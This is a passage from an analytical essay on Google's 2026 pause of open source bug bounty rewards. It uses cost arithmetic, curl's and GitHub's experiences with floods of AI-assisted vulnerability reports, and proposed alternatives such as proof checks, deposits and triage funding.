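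| Valid share | Reports per valid finding | Review hours per valid finding |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | About 3 | 6.25 |
| 15% | About 7 | 13 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 |

If an hour of an engineer's time costs $150, also an invented figure, Google would spend about $940 on review for each valid finding if 32% of reports were valid, and $6,000 if 5% were. In 2025 it typically paid $500 to $7,500 for a product vulnerability in a flagship project, so at 5% it could easily spend more on finding a valid report than on rewarding it.

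The formula's weak point is its assumption that bad reports take as long to check as good ones. If an engineer needed two hours for a valid report but could dismiss an invalid one in ten minutes, each valid finding would take just over five hours even if only 5% of reports were valid. But the most convincing bad reports can take longer to check than good ones, as with the unreachable overflow in `copy_caption`. The strength of this premise therefore depends on how long Google's engineers spend on a typical bad report, which Google hasn't published.

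Invalid reports can still be useful. Stenberg says about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received during most of 2026 described ordinary bugs, which had no security impact, though many were worth fixing. About 15% more described real vulnerabilities, so more than half of the reports pointed to an actual problem. A company with the same mix could truthfully say that about 85% of its reports were "not valid".

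### Whether money attracts the bad reports

Somebody who cares only about money gains by submitting a report whenever:

chance of payment × reward > cost of producing the report

Suppose the reward is $500 and each report has a one in 100 chance of earning it, so a report is worth $5 on average. Someone who spends three hours writing a report by hand, and values that time at $20 an hour, loses $55 on average. Someone who pays $1 for an AI model to write it gains $4. The second person can send 100 reports for $100 and expect to earn $500. If each report takes two hours to check, Google's engineers spend 198 hours on the 99 bad ones. The odds and costs are invented, but the imbalance would remain under most realistic numbers.

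Curl's actual figures made sending a report look like an even better bet. The average award was $1,220, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024), so at a 5% success rate a report would earn its sender $61 on average. A careless sender would presumably succeed less often, but an AI-written report costs far less than $61 to produce.

Curl is also the best test of this premise, because it ended its rewards on January 31, 2026 but kept accepting reports. By then its bounty program had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

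| Period | Rewards | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fell substantially | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

The drop in February fits the calculation. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and Stenberg wondered whether some people hadn't worked out where to send reports. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying rewards, and reports soon arrived faster than ever. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes them as much better too. When somebody asked what curl had done to improve them, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

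If the number of reports doubled and the confirmed share roughly tripled, curl was receiving confirmed vulnerabilities about six times as fast as in 2025. The number of reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities rose by about three-quarters. Better reports therefore gave the maintainers more work, and by May they were getting more than one report a day.

A project can get a flood of reports without offering money, and offering money doesn't always bring one. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to Ruby, Rails and Node.js, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or declined slightly in the year before curl ended its bounty. Payments may still affect how many of the reports are bad, but curl's experience doesn't show whether they do, because AI models improved at about the time its payments stopped.

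The curl result weakens the case for ending rewards but strengthens the case for refusing reports. If money were the main reason people sent reports, Google could have stopped paying and left the form open. It did that for OT2 and OT3 product vulnerabilities in April, then closed the form to them in October. Unpaid reports may have kept coming, or Google may have wanted one rule for every tier. The monthly number of OT2 and OT3 reports after April would show which explanation is right.

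### Whether milder measures could have worked

Google had not tried every milder measure before October. Its March proof requirement covered only memory corruption, and neither the March nor the April change limited how many reports one person could send.

Node.js's experience suggests that mild limits can fail quickly. Its security team received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than it could handle. The team then required researchers on HackerOne to have a Signal, a score that reflects the quality of their past reports, of at least 1.0, according to Node.js's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*. At first, newcomers without a score could still send a limited number of reports. By February 19, the team had stopped accepting their reports through HackerOne and told them to make contact on Slack instead.

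GitHub combined several measures. It knew that some bounties had shut down and wrote, "We don't want to go that direction." It began judging reports more strictly on whether they included a working proof of concept, and it replaced cash with branded merchandise for low-risk findings that led to a fix. On July 27, 2026 it cut its public rewards and reserved higher ones for an invited group, with these amounts from GitHub (2026):

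| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for GitHub's invited group with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. GitHub's public rewards fell by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

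Lower rewards alone do little to deter people whose reports cost almost nothing to produce. If a report costs $1 and could earn $10,000, the sender still gains on average when the chance of success is better than one in 10,000. GitHub's other new limit, which gives researchers without a high enough Signal at most four initial submissions, probably matters more, because someone would need 25 accounts to send 100 bad reports.

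Google itself used reward sizes to manage Chrome reports. In spring 2026 it cut the base reward for memory corruption to $500, the same as when the bounty opened in 2010. SecurityWeek reports that researchers pointed out some rewards were now ten times smaller, and that Google also began phasing out certain bonuses after a surge in AI-driven submissions. At the same time, Google raised the top reward for an attack on its Pixel phones to $1.5 million. The revision favored flaws that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*.

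On October 13, less than two weeks after the open source pause began, Google partly reversed its cuts to the Chrome bug bounty. It raised the base reward for memory corruption to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new focus on complex memory safety flaws. In November, Google added a $250,000 reward for design flaws in its cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*).

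Google was therefore paying more for reports of memory corruption in Chrome while refusing them for Go and Protocol Buffers. It clearly did not object to AI-assisted work in general. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Google paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a Chrome attack that researchers built in six days with an OpenAI model.

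Google probably treated the two programs differently because Chrome's team was better equipped to handle the reports. That supports the claim that some of Google's reviewers are overstretched. It also shows that Google knew how to keep a bounty open during a surge and chose not to for open source.

### Whether somebody else will find the lost flaws

Google has good tools of its own, as its results with Perfetto and Chrome show. If those tools cover the open source projects well enough, outsiders would mostly report bugs Google already knows about.

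Curl's experience casts doubt on this. Anthropic's Mythos model found one low-severity problem in its first scan of curl. At about that time, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and the number had reached 18 by June 12, 2026, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of that day. Other people, most of them also using AI, had evidently found many vulnerabilities that Mythos had missed in that scan. Repeated scans would narrow the gap, but outsiders bring different models, instructions and ideas about where to look.

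Paid experts are another substitute. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. By June 12, curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability. If the engineer worked 40 hours, that matches the 40 hours per valid finding in the hypothetical 5% case. Hired reviewers don't necessarily find flaws with less work than a bounty full of bad reports, although the other issues also gave curl's developers bugs to fix.

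AI also makes it riskier for researchers to send public patches, as Google suggested. When curl publishes security fixes, people immediately run them through AI models to look for related mistakes, Stenberg says, and attackers can do the same.

This premise is the weakest of the five. Google will surely find some of the flaws that go unreported because of the pause, but it has published nothing to show that it will find most of them.

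### What the pause costs

Of the 62 awards made in 2025, about 23 to 53 went to product vulnerabilities and other security issues, depending on how many went to supply chain reports. At that rate, a six-month pause would block at most 12 to 26 reports that would have earned money. The April cuts lower this estimate because they had already removed some of those rewards. Better AI tools raise it, perhaps by a lot if Google's program sees anything like curl's sixfold increase.

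A researcher who doesn't want to send a patch or report a product vulnerability for nothing can now keep quiet, publish the flaw, or sell it. A bounty pays researchers to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, and the pause removes that payment. Most flaws in small developer tools probably have few buyers, so researchers seem more likely to keep quiet than to sell. But keeping quiet doesn't protect anyone if an attacker finds the same flaw.

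That danger has grown because attackers can use the same AI tools. Stenberg warned in April that it was probably a good time for "the bad guys", who could find many flaws before projects had time to fix them. Refusing reports doesn't slow attackers. The best reply is that unread reports don't protect users either, so the pause does less harm than it seems to if Google's engineers had already fallen behind.

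Curl is the closest precedent for refusing reports altogether. The project accepted none in July 2026 and asked researchers to come back in August. Stenberg recalled that the maintainers felt relieved within days and finally had time for other work. One report reached him by private email, and he ignored it. He knew of no resulting attacks, but said it was too early to be sure.

The break didn't solve the underlying problem. In October curl's main maintainers still felt "strained, overloaded", and the project was about to fix 22 vulnerabilities in one release. One of them was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. It could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, although curl considered a successful attack unlikely. Anthropic reported it on September 15, curl confirmed it within hours, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks. If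 Anthropic had found the flaw in early July, during the break, curl would have asked it to wait before reporting it.

Google has not announced an end to its pause, which will last at least three times as long as curl's unless Google reopens the category before 2027. Google's pause is narrower than curl's, since researchers can still submit supply chain reports. Google also has far more staff to look for flaws in the meantime.

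The pause hurts honest researchers even if no attack ever results. Google announced it on the day it took effect, so someone who had spent September on an unfinished report had no chance to rush it in beforehand. GitHub gave at least five days' notice of its new rewards and honored the old ones for reports already filed.

### Other ways to limit bad reports

Automatically checking the proof sent with a report would probably suit Google best. For memory corruption, the submission form could run the sender's file through the existing OSS-Fuzz target and reject the report if nothing crashed, so no engineer would have to read an invented claim. Google could devise similar tests for some other flaws, such as checking whether submitted text gets a script past Angular's HTML sanitizer.

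Engineers can't use such a check to tell which real bugs matter, though. Stenberg notes that AI has made working demonstrations easy to produce. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that checks open source code, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with ways to reproduce them. Curl confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. A proof check would have let most of the 36 ordinary bugs through.

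Reputation limits have the opposite weakness, since they filter reports by sender and ignore the evidence. Stenberg doubted in 2025 that they would help, because a person with a bad record can open a new account. A strict limit on new accounts prevents this but shuts out real newcomers, and most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters. GitHub's allowance of four submissions is a reasonable compromise that Google could copy without closing the program to anyone with a genuine flaw to report.

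A refundable deposit could make it unprofitable to send reports that are unlikely to be valid. In the $500 example, a sender with a 1% chance of success gains $4 per report on average. A $5 deposit, which Google would return only for valid reports, would turn that into a loss of about 95 cents. A researcher with a 50% chance would lose an average of $2.50 in deposits, against an expected reward of $250. Larger rewards would require larger deposits, about $75 for a $7,500 reward.

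Stenberg rejected requiring a refundable deposit for curl bug reports because international payments and refunds are a burden and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Google already pays researchers around the world, so handling the payments should be less of an obstacle. Disputes might be worse, because a researcher who disagreed with a rejection would have lost money as well as time. A deposit also wouldn't deter people who wrongly believe their AI-generated findings are real, and Stenberg thought many of curl's bad reporters were sincere.

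Since October 26, curl has also tried handling less serious flaws in public. Anyone can help assess reports that curl rates low or medium severity, while high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Google could do the same for its less sensitive projects, but it would need outsiders to work unpaid for one of the world's richest companies.

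Funding triage would address the shortage of people. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI have given $12.5 million to help open source maintainers process AI-generated reports, according to daily.dev. Two security groups, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money, which will pay for AI tools. Divided among the 1,320 projects that OSS-Fuzz covered in 2025, the money would come to about $9,500 per project.

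That might pay for useful software, but it wouldn't pay for many people to write fixes, which is the help Stenberg wants most. The fund is also meant for open source maintainers in general, so it doesn't replace a triage team for Google's own bounty, which Google could fund separately. At the invented rate of $150 an hour, spending two hours on each of 1,920 reports, ten times the 2025 total, would cost $576,000 a year. That is more than the open source program paid in rewards in 2025, but only about 3% of what Google paid across all its bounties.
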